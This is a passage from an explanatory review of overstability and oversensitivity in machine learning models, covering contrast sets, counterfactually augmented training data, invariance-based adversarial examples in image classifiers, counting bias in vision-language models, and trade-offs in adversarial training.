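| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1% |
| DROP: questions that need counting or sorting | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| UD English: to which word does a phrase belong? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3% |

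The altered examples were not much harder for people. When Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the ten datasets, they scored between 0.4 points (on film reviews) and 6.8 points lower on the altered examples than on the originals.

Inconsistency indicates overstability most clearly when there are only two labels and the edit switches them. A model that gets only one of the two versions right must then have given both the same label. Nearly all the failures on film reviews were of this kind. The model mislabelled about 6% of the originals and 16% of the altered reviews. These add up to the 22% of pairs that were inconsistent, so the model can hardly ever have got both versions wrong.

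When a task has more possible answers, a model may change its answer and still be wrong, so the consistency score mixes overstability with other mistakes. Gardner and colleagues nonetheless see a clear case of overstability in the last row. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The model could almost never switch between these two readings.

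In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had online workers write similar pairs, mainly as training data. The workers made negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, without unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. Other workers edited SNLI sentences to fit each of the other two labels.

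Among models trained on 1,700 unedited reviews, a simple word-counting classifier fell from 80.0% accuracy on original reviews to 51.0% on revised ones, about the level of guessing, while BERT fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Workers had revised each review to switch its label, so a model that gets the original right and the revised version wrong is overstable. The word-counting classifier had learned to treat words such as "romantic" as positive and "horror" as negative, and the workers had no reason to change those words.

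### CheckList's invariance and directional tests

CheckList, the testing method of Ribeiro and colleagues, covers both errors: its invariance tests measure oversensitivity, and its stricter directional tests can catch overstability. The tests for duplicate questions show the difference well, because almost the same edit can test for either error. The model has to decide whether two questions ask the same thing:

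| Edit | Required result | BERT fails | RoBERTa fails | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a name in both questions | Same answer as before | 11.8% | 9.4% | Oversensitivity |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Same answer as before | 18.2% | 12.0% | Oversensitivity |
| Change a name in only one question | "Not duplicates" | 35.1% | 30.1% | Overstability, if the model said "duplicates" before |

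In an example of the last kind, one question asks what India thinks of Donald Trump, and the edit changes the name in the other to John Green. The invariance tests alone would miss the more common error in these models.

### Whether training on such pairs helps

Kaushik and colleagues found clear benefits for film reviews. They compared BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews with BERT trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revised versions:

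| Test | Accuracy, originals only | Accuracy, originals and revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Revised film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter messages | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The last three rows matter most because those texts came from other sources and nobody had edited them. In the combined data, a word that the workers did not change appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so it no longer helps the model predict the label.

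Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, had workers make small changes to roughly 4,000 yes/no questions about texts, expanding the set to 17,000. Training on the altered questions was worthwhile if each cost at most 60% as much as a new one, because the same budget then bought more examples. At equal cost, altered questions were about as useful as new ones. They paid workers $0.20 per altered question and estimated that a new one might cost $0.60.

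The results for SNLI are worse. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 original and edited pairs from Kaushik and colleagues and on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The edited data gave no advantage on sentence pairs from other kinds of text. The model trained on edited pairs also did worse on sentences ending with the added words "and false is not true", which do not change the correct label. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened a link between negation words and the label "contradiction", which would mean that training on meaning-changing edits made the model more oversensitive to negation.

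Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose a text says that two children are eating pizza, and workers turn "The two children are eating" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears under both labels, so a model may learn to ignore it and rely only on verbs. It will then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three". The process that makes a model ignore "horror" in film reviews can therefore make it ignore words that matter.

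Joshi and He work this out for a linear model, which adds up weighted clues. Some clues are genuine, with average strengths that form a vector μ of length 1, and others are misleading but equally strong in the training data. If the workers edit only some of the genuine clues, with strengths μ₁, the edited data gives a worse model than unedited data whenever

‖μ₁‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767

Under these simplified assumptions, the edits have to cover roughly three quarters of the genuine signal before they are sure to do no harm.

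Their experiments with RoBERTa support the same conclusion. They trained it on 1,400 SNLI examples, half of them edits that only inserted words. Compared with training on 1,400 ordinary examples, this raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3% but lowered accuracy on edits involving negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. Training on the same number of examples but more kinds of edit improved accuracy on sentence pairs from other sources.

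Varying the edits may therefore help more than adding edits of the same kind. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite film reviews more freely instead of changing as few words as possible. In some settings, training on these looser versions improved sentiment classifiers more than training on human-written pairs.

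## Images that change class while the network's output stays the same, 2018–2019

While language researchers were rewriting questions to find overstable models, Jacobsen and colleagues found the same error in image classifiers. In their 2018 paper, a network gives exactly the same scores to pictures of quite different objects. They argue that this happens because ordinary training does not require a network to use every feature that matters.

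### The two definitions

For an image x, a classifier computes a list of scores F(x), also called logits, with one score per class. Its answer f(x) is the class with the highest score. An altered image x′ can match x in the activations of some layer, in the scores, or only in the answer. A match at one stage guarantees a match at the later stages, because the network computes them from the earlier ones.

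With o as the oracle, the two definitions are:

- **Perturbation-based adversarial example:** an algorithm turns x into x′ so that f(x′) ≠ f(x) and f(x′) ≠ o(x′).
- **Invariance-based adversarial example:** o(x′) ≠ o(x), although x′ and x match at one of the three stages, so that f(x′) = f(x).

These definitions are close to oversensitivity and overstability, but each is a little broader. The first doesn't require the correct answer to stay the same, so it also covers a 3 that someone redraws as an 8 and the classifier then calls a 5. Jacobsen and colleagues add that condition, o(x′) = o(x), when they compare the two kinds of example. The second doesn't require the classifier to have got the original right, a condition some later papers added.

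Neither definition includes a perturbation budget. Jacobsen and colleagues wanted to find out what a network ignores in general, not only which small changes to a given image it ignores.

### One mistake, two starting points

As with the clinic's messages, the same wrong answer can be either error, depending on the starting point. Jacobsen and colleagues call this a "change of reference". For a wrongly classified picture x′ and two starting points, x₁ and x₂, they write:

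x′ = x₁ + Δx₁, with f(x′) ≠ f(x₁) and o(x′) = o(x₁)

x′ = x₂ + Δx₂, with f(x′) = f(x₂) and o(x′) ≠ o(x₂)

Imagine a handwritten 3 whose two gaps someone gradually closes until it is an 8. People read it as a 3 until the gaps are half closed, but an imaginary classifier switches to "8" when they are 30% closed. Three of the pictures along the way are:

| Picture | Gaps closed | Correct answer | Classifier's answer |
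|---|---|---|---|
| A (x₁) | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| B (x′) | 40% | 3 | 8 |
| C (x₂) | 80% | 8 | 8 |

From A to B, the correct answer stays 3 but the classifier's answer changes to "8", which is oversensitivity. From C to B, the correct answer changes from 8 to 3 but the classifier still answers "8", which is overstability. Moving the classifier's threshold to 50% would remove both errors.

A limit on the size of the change can hide one of the two descriptions of the mistake. If an attacker may open or close the gaps by at most 25 percentage points, they can reach B from A but not from C. A test with that limit would record the mistake only as oversensitivity, even if it started from both A and C. The route from x₂ is also the longer one in the diagram that Jacobsen and colleagues use to explain the idea.

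### A network that can run backwards

It is hard to find out which other pictures would get the same scores from an ordinary network, because the network discards information at many steps. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built one that discards nothing, which they call a fully invertible RevNet. It turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers, and running it backwards turns the list into the picture again. A few of these numbers, s, serve as the class scores. The rest, r, play no part in the answer:

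G(x) = (s, r)

To construct an example, the researchers took s₁ from one picture and r₂ from another, joined them and ran the network backwards:

x′ = G⁻¹(s₁, r₂)

The new image must have exactly the same class scores as the first one, because running it forward through the network gives back the numbers it was made from.

A made-up picture with two pixels shows how this can change the correct answer. Suppose the task is to say which pixel is brighter, and the network computes the total brightness and the difference but uses only the total to classify:

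| Picture | Left, right | Total (used) | Left minus right (unused) | Brighter pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1 | 4 | 2 | Left |
| Second | 1, 5 | 6 | −4 | Right |
| Joined | 0, 4 | 4 | −4 | Right |

If every training picture with a brighter left pixel has a total of 4, and all the others have a total of 6, this classifier makes no mistakes in training. But it gives the joined picture the same answer as the first picture, "left", which is now wrong.

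The invertible network was about as accurate as some standard classifiers of the time. Its error rate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18 and 24.7% for ResNet50. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, its error rate was 0.39%.

### Spheres, digits and photographs

The first test used artificial data, so the correct class of every input could be calculated. Each input was a list of 100 numbers giving the position of a point in 100 dimensions. The point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10, and the network was trained to classify points by sphere. After training on 500,000 points, it classified all 100,000 new ones correctly. Yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction.

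They explain how this is possible with a simpler classifier that ignores the last number in the list. It computes

√(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₉₉²)

and answers "outer" if the result is above 5.5. One number in a hundred contributes little to the distance of a typical point. The result for a point on the outer sphere is usually around 9.95 instead of 10, so the classifier is right on practically every random point. But someone can take a point on the inner sphere and raise x₁₀₀ to just under 10, which puts it on the outer sphere while the classifier's result doesn't change at all. When Jacobsen and colleagues tried a classifier of this kind, it reached perfect accuracy on ordinary points and fell to the level of guessing once they had moved the inner ones.

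With both digits and photographs, the joined pictures looked like the second picture but kept the network's scores for the first. On ImageNet, all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same while the object in the photograph changed. The photographs looked fairly natural, apart from occasional coloured blotches. The evidence consists of example pictures, some chosen at random. Jacobsen and colleagues do not report how often people would name a different object.

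To check that the result did not depend on their unusual network, they also tested ResNet152, an ordinary classifier that cannot run backwards. They adjusted the pixels of one picture, x̃, in 3,000 small steps to bring its K = 1,000 scores as close as possible to those of another picture, x:

minimise (1/K) Σₖ (F(x)ₖ − F(x̃)ₖ)²

This also worked, though the scores matched only approximately. It is weaker evidence of overstability because the search, like a conventional attack, starts with a picture of one object and changes it until the network gives it the scores of a picture of another. The result is a case of oversensitivity when compared with the original picture, and of overstability only when compared with the picture whose scores it matches.

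Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognise digits using only the unused numbers r. It got 0.34% of the test digits wrong, slightly fewer than the 0.39% for the invertible network's own scores. This is the best evidence that the network ignored useful features, because r alone was enough to identify almost every digit.

### What cross-entropy training leaves out

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for a single picture is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers this loss from 0.69 to 0.01, after which it can fall almost no further. If a few features are enough to identify the class in the training data, minimising the loss does not require the network to use any others. The two-pixel classifier, for example, does not have to compare the pixels as long as their total identifies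 the class.

Jacobsen and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information, I(y; x), which measures how much x reveals about the label y. For the invertible network,

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; r | s)

The last term is the information r adds about the label once s is known. Training increases I(y; s). When s contains all the information about the label, the last term is zero, but r can still contain the same information on its own. This duplication is harmless until an edit breaks the link between s and the correct class. The network then gives a wrong answer, although r still contains the right one.

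### Training the network to leave nothing over

The proposed remedy is to make r useless. While the network learns to classify from s, a second classifier tries to read the label from r, and the network also learns to make it fail. The combined loss for one picture is

−log p(y | s) + log q(y | r)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to the correct label. The second classifier tries to increase this quantity and the network tries to decrease it. A further term makes the training more stable and encourages s and r to be independent of each other.

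Jacobsen and colleagues prove that this protects the class scores under three assumptions:

1. The training succeeds completely, so that r reveals nothing about the label of an ordinary picture.
2. The alteration does not put information about the label into r.
3. Knowing r does not make s more informative about the label.

The scores then contain all the information about the label that is left in the altered picture. (The printed theorem compares the scores with the original pictures instead, but the proof supports only the version for altered pictures.) The theorem does not guarantee that the network will use those scores correctly.

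The new loss did not make the network worse at classifying ordinary MNIST digits, and its error rate was 0.38%. Joining parts of two pictures now changed only the style of the handwriting. The second classifier's error rate rose from 0.34% to 27.70%, but random guessing among ten digits would be wrong about 90% of the time. So r still contained a lot of information about the digit, and the first assumption held only in part.

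A harder test gave the network a deliberate shortcut. In one version, the position of a single extra pixel revealed the digit in every training picture, and the test pictures did not have that pixel. In another, each digit had its own type of background texture during training, and the test pictures mixed the textures at random. The error rates on the test pictures were:

| Network and training | Pixel removed | Textures mixed |
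|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, added loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 38%, but this compares the ResNet with the invertible network. On the same network, the added loss lowered the error rate by about 22 points in the first version and 14 in the second, but the network still misclassified more than a third of the pictures without the pixel.

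Removing the pixel does not change which digit the picture shows, so the network's mistakes are oversensitivity when the picture is compared with the version that has the pixel. The network makes these mistakes because it ignores the digit's shape. Jia and Liang had reasoned the same way about distracting sentences the year before.

### Found again

Researchers evidently discovered overstability twice, first in language and then in images. The image paper cites neither Jia and Liang's 2017 paper nor Niu and Bansal's dialogue study, nor any other work on reading comprehension or dialogue. Its references are mainly about attacks on images, reversible networks and information theory. Someone on the team may still have known of the earlier work, but the paper's terms, definitions and tests all have other origins.

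Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training a classifier to resist small changes to its input, a defence against oversensitivity, can make it more overstable.

### Animals with an extra leg

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, make a similar error when someone alters a familiar subject. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They asked five models, including Gemini-2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had. In a preliminary check, the models counted correctly on every unaltered picture, but their accuracy on the altered animals averaged 2.12%. Across seven kinds of picture, including logos, flags and chessboards, their accuracy averaged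 17.05%, and they gave the answer that the researchers predicted from the usual pattern 75.70% of the time.

Some of these alterations are hard to spot. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. The preliminary check covered only 66 pictures, so it does not show that the model classified the original of every altered picture correctly.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, come closer to the strict definition of overstability. They tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 197 pairs of original and altered pictures from the same collection. It counted correctly on 138 originals and repeated its answer on 131 of their altered versions, an overstability rate of 95%.

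Newer models do better on pictures with more obvious changes, but they are still far behind people. For Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, 16 models counted parts of familiar subjects, such as a rabbit's ears, in 554 pairs of pictures. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and the researchers switched their reasoning off:

| | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
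|---|---|---|
| People (majority of 25) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

In 77% of their mistakes on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. If they were simply bad at counting, their wrong answers would be more varied. They gave the usual number more often for pictures with a part removed (about two thirds) than for those with parts added (22% to 36%).

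Claude Sonnet 5's score also shows why ordinary counting tests cannot detect the problem. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% on Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026) in November 2026, but a model can score high on unaltered pictures and very low on altered ones.

Mentioning the usual fact in the question is another way to push a model toward the usual answer. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, using counting tasks and altered objects, clothing and medical scans. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the original pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones. Some of that drop may come from the wording of the questions, whereas Vo and colleagues and Alzahrani and colleagues used neutral wording.

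### Whether the models can see the extra leg

As with the invertible network, the models often contain the correct information, but it has little effect on their answers. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, which process the picture before the language model does. The classifier identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues did the same at every layer of the language model. In about half of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the usual count, the correct count was clearly readable at some middle layer before the usual one replaced it.

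The explanation that Jacobsen and colleagues gave for image classifiers would fit here too. In ordinary pictures, recognising a hen is enough to know that it has two legs, so a model seldom gains anything by counting them. Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to weaken this shortcut:

| Change | Gain in accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| Write "animal" instead of "parrot" in the question | Almost none |
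| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 4.3 points |
| Warn that some pictures are altered | 4.3 points |
| Let the model reason first (four models) | 3.8 points |
| Direct the model's attention to the parts (14 models) | 3.3 points |

The first row suggests that the models recognise the subject from the picture and do not need its name to recall the usual number. The other gains are small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people.

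Giving a model examples with correct answers can help much more. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) placed 16 example pictures with correct answers before each question, mixing altered and ordinary pictures where possible. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B, a large open model, rose by 27.2 points on altered pictures and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. Many of its earlier mistakes were therefore not due to an inability to see the change. Vo and colleagues had found no benefit from such examples, but they tested other models and chose their examples differently.

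The average does not show a drop in accuracy in one of the five tasks. When Qwen3-VL 235B counted animals' legs, the examples raised its accuracy on altered pictures by 29.4 points but lowered it on ordinary animals by 6.3 points.

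## Training against one error can worsen the other, 2020–2022

Developers usually defend a model against oversensitivity by training it to keep its answer when the input is edited slightly. Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that this can make image classifiers more overstable, because some slight edits do change the correct answer. The same group had reported a first version of the experiment in a 2019 workshop paper led by Jacobsen. In 2022, Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in language models trained to ignore synonym substitutions.

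### Why no single budget is right

Adversarial training needs some measure of distance between inputs, such as the number of pixels that differ or the largest change to any one pixel. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance "aligned" with the oracle if every input with the same correct answer as x is closer to x than any input with a different one:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever o(x₁) = o(x) and o(x₂) ≠ o(x)

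Distance-oracle misalignment occurs when, for some input x, an input with a different true label is at least as close to x as one with the same label. The usual distance measures clearly have this problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while adding random noise of exactly the same size to the original left the bird looking untouched.

Write ε* for the size of the smallest edit that gives x a different correct answer. The argument then runs as follows:

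1. Take an x for which the distance is misaligned, and let x₂ be the nearest input with a different correct answer. It lies at distance ε*.
2. Because of the misalignment, some input x₁ lies farther away than x₂ but has the same correct answer as x.
3. If a developer trains the model to keep its answer within a budget below ε*, x₁ lies outside the budget. The model may still get it wrong, which would be oversensitivity.
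4. If the budget is above ε*, x₂ lies inside it. A model that has learned what the training demands keeps its old answer there, which is overstability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that closing the gaps of a handwritten 3 changes 12 pixels and makes it an 8, while moving the 3 slightly sideways changes 60 pixels and leaves it a 3:

| Budget | The 8 (12 pixels away) | The shifted 3 (60 pixels away) |
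|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | Outside the budget | Outside, so the model may misread it |
| 30 pixels | Inside, so the model calls it "3" | Outside, so the model may misread it |
| 80 pixels | Inside, so the model calls it "3" | Inside, so the model calls it "3", correctly |

With the middle budget, the model can make both errors.

The argument is stronger for overstability than for oversensitivity. A large budget forces overstability if the training succeeds, while a small budget allows oversensitivity but does not guarantee it, because a model may read shifted digits correctly for other reasons. With an aligned distance, a large budget would still force overstability, but a developer could choose a budget for x that avoids both errors.

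Developers also tend to use one budget for all images, although ε* varies. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* gives examples of low-contrast images that come to look like another class at budgets that leave high-contrast images recognisable.

### Why a perfect distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

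Someone with an aligned distance for handwritten digits could classify any new picture correctly by storing one picture of each digit and picking the nearest. If the new picture shows a 3, alignment means that the stored 3 is closer to it than the other nine are. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance by setting it to 0 for two pictures in the same class and 1 for two pictures in different classes.

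So a developer who could build the distance would no longer need to train the classifier. The proof does not rule out distances that are merely better than counting pixels. Alignment is also very strict, since it requires every possible 3 to be closer to a given 3 than any 8 is. A distance reliable only for small edits to ordinary pictures would still help.

### Digits that people read differently

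Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits from MNIST to test whether real classifiers had this problem. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which classifiers had become robust to fairly large changes.

Their first attack tries to change as few pixels as possible. Starting from an 8, for example, it works like this:

1. A program takes the training pictures of all other digits and rotates, shifts, slants and resizes them a little, which should not change what they show.
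2. It picks the result that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, say a 3.
3. It sorts the differing pixels into clusters and copies various combinations of clusters into the 8.
4. A generative network, trained to produce digits, scores how much each result looks like a real 3, so that the program can leave out clusters that are not needed.

The last two steps halved the number of changed pixels on average. Successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

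A second attack can change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 of the range from black to white. It blends the original with a suitable picture of another digit as far as this limit allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label:

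| Attack | Digits that people read differently |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, by program | 55% |
| At most 0.3 per pixel, by program | 21% |
| At most 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| At most 0.4 per pixel, by program | 37% |
| At most 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

The 55% may be slightly too high for that threshold. The text lists 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 when there were only 100 digits. The 2019 paper's text has 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100, though its table also has 55%. Perhaps 55 is the number of digits whose most common label was new, whether or not 70% of the judges chose it.

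A person could turn most digits into other digits within a budget of 0.4. The program missed many of these changes, which explains the gap between 37% and 88%.

### Robust classifiers agreed with people less often

Tramèr and colleagues next gave the digits that people read differently to six classifiers. All six had labelled 99% of unaltered digits correctly. The table shows how often each agreed with the new human label on the digits altered by program:

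| Classifier | Few pixels | At most 0.3 per pixel | At most 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarial training, limit on each pixel | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Filter against changes to few pixels | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Adversarial training, limit on the sum of squared changes | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

ABS and Binary-ABS are two versions of a defence called "analysis by synthesis". The asterisks mark changes that the defence was not designed to withstand.

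Every robust classifier did worse than the undefended one on all three sets. The most striking case was Binary-ABS, which correctly classified 60% of digits under attacks of up to 0.4 by the usual scoring, which keeps the original label, but only 8% of the digits that people read differently.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. Only 21 of the digits altered by up to 0.3 had changed label, so each one accounts for almost five percentage points in that column. The undefended classifier also got two thirds of them wrong, so robust training cannot be the only cause of overstability. In the 2019 paper, the undefended classifier agreed with people on only 54% of the digits with few changed pixels, slightly less than two of the robust classifiers did. The robust classifiers' scores on that attack are the same in both papers, so the clear gap in the 2020 paper came from a different score for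 the undefended classifier.

A second experiment avoids this problem by using a single network design. Tramèr and colleagues trained it repeatedly, with per-pixel budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered digits, and even budgets below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat.

Training protected the network only against attacks within the training budget. A network trained at 0.3 kept the original label on 92% of digits under a standard attack of that size, but on only 7% at 0.4. Overstability extended beyond the budget, since training at 0.2 already made the network worse on digits altered by 0.3 or more. This does not follow from the argument about budgets, because those digits lie outside the budget.

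*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) also compared two networks of the same design. Adversarial training raised accuracy under a standard attack from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered agreement with people on 100 of Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits from 80.0% to 57.9%.

### A guarantee that holds and does not help

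Tramèr and colleagues tested a 2019 defence with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. This means that the classifier is mathematically proven to give the original label for 87% of the MNIST test digits, however an attacker changes the pixels within that limit.

The classifier gave the original label to 96% of the 100 digits that the program had altered by up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 60% of them according to the paper's introduction, and on 63% according to the results section. The second figure fits better with the rest of the study, in which people read 37 of the 100 digits differently after the change. On the 50 digits altered by hand, the classifier agreed with people only 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

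The proof is correct. It guarantees that the answer will not change, and in these cases the answer should have changed.

### A feature that is too robust

It is not obvious why such a classifier can do well on ordinary test digits. If its budget covers pictures of other digits, the training data should contradict it.

The 2019 paper illustrates this with a classifier that first turns every pixel with a brightness below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so this step loses little. It also makes the classifier very robust, because raising a black pixel to 0.4 has no effect. But people can see a stroke with a brightness of 0.4, and such strokes can turn a 1 into a 4. The classifier removes them before classifying the digit. MNIST contains hardly any digits with grey strokes, so neither training nor ordinary testing exposes the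 problem.

Tramèr and colleagues formalise the idea with an artificial task. The label z is +1 or −1, and each input consists of a list of features:

- x₁ = z/2, so its sign always gives the correct answer.
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- d further features are mostly noise and lean towards z by only 1/√d each.

The larger the constant k, the less often x₂ has the right sign. Among all inputs that could occur, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ has the right sign 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless. Datasets leave out unusual inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues represent this by setting k just above 1. With k = 1.02, x₂ has the right sign 99% of the time.

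Now suppose an attacker may change each feature by up to 0.6:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| x₂ | 1 | At least 0.4 |
| Correct answer (sign of x₁) | + | − |
| Answer of a classifier that uses only x₂ | + | + |

The classifier is overstable here, but by the usual scoring it is about 99% accurate even against changes of up to 0.99, because no such change can reverse the sign of x₂. Training against changes larger than 0.5 favours this classifier, since changes that large can reverse x₁ and the weak features.

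Ordinary training has the opposite problem in this task. The model also uses the weak features, because together they are informative in the tidy dataset. An attacker can then change the model's answer by shifting each weak feature by on the order of 1/√d, which is tiny when there are many such features.

MNIST seems to contain features like x₂. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels. This number should be of very little use for telling whether a picture shows an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good clue, and changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect it.

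### Adding shifted digits or relabelled ones

If developers know that a feature should not matter, they can vary it at random during training so that it no longer helps predict the label. In the toy task, randomising everything except x₁ would leave the classifier with only x₁ to rely on.

Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted MNIST digits before adding the usual adversarial changes. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often on the altered digits. Training a network to be robust to large adversarial changes also became harder, as one would hope if that robustness had depended on misleading clues. But networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

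Rauter and colleagues tried something more direct and trained their network on 500 digits that Tramèr and colleagues' program had altered. They labelled them in two ways, either by keeping the original label or by asking ten people:

| Training | Accuracy, ordinary digits | Accuracy under standard attack | Agreement with people, altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
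| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with original labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together, human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The third row gives the result of copying the old label onto an image that now shows something else. The fourth row shows the reverse trade-off, where training against overstability raised agreement with people by nine points but lowered the score under the standard attack by almost 37 points.

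Training on both kinds of digit at once gave a much better balance. The scores fluctuated during training, and after 923 rounds they were 87% and 76%. At that point the model was almost as robust as one given adversarial training alone, and far less overstable. Rauter and colleagues may have picked this point because its test scores were good, and both tests used only 100 digits, so the result needs repeating. Still, it suggests that much of the trade-off in the second row was avoidable.

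### Synonyms and antonyms

Language models show the same pattern, usually in a milder form. *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary BERT and RoBERTa with versions trained by FreeLB, a method that slightly shifts the numbers representing each word during training. On film reviews with some words replaced by synonyms, FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy from 88.7% to 91.9%. On Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, which contain reviews that people had edited to reverse their label, its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.7%. RoBERTa lost only 0.4 points on the contrast sets.

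Chen and colleagues found larger effects a year later with SAFER, a training method that randomly replaces words with synonyms and can also certify that a model is robust to such swaps. They tested it on MNLI, which has sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI, and on QQP, in which a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning.

Their synonym attack may replace any number of words and succeeds if the model changes its answer. Their antonym attack may replace only one word and succeeds if the model keeps its answer. Since an antonym is unlikely to turn two different questions into duplicates, they used the antonym attack only on pairs of duplicate questions. For similar reasons, they left out MNLI pairs with the "neither" label.

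On MNLI, SAFER reduced the success rate of synonym attacks on RoBERTa from 31% to 10% but raised the rate for antonym attacks from 56% to 67%. With smaller training batches, synonym attacks succeeded even less often and antonym attacks even more often. Chen and colleagues think the model was overfitting to the synonym swaps.

### Balanced Adversarial Training

Their remedy, Balanced Adversarial Training, uses both kinds of swap. A model represents each text internally as a list of numbers, and the method tries to make these lists reflect meaning. It moves the version with synonyms, x_syn, closer to the original x and pushes the version with an antonym, x_ant, away from it. One variant adds this term to the ordinary loss:

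L = max(0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant))

Here d is the distance between two representations, from 0 to 1, and m is a margin. Three invented cases with m = 1, the value that worked best, show the effect:

| d(x, x_syn) | d(x, x_ant) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the model treats synonym and antonym alike. With this margin, the loss reaches zero only when the synonym makes no difference and the antonym makes the greatest possible difference. By contrast, Niu and Bansal's max-margin loss for dialogue reached zero once the old reply had become about 10% less likely.

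A second variant handles the two distances separately:

L = α · d(x, x_syn) + β · max(0, m − d(x, x_ant))

The weights α and β let a developer decide which error matters more. The success rates of the attacks were:

| Training | Synonyms, RoBERTa on MNLI | Antonyms, RoBERTa on MNLI | Synonyms, BERT on QQP | Antonyms, BERT on QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
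| A2T | 19.8% | 56.8% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.0% | 67.2% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced, separate distances | 27.3% | 38.7% | 16.0% | 22.5% |
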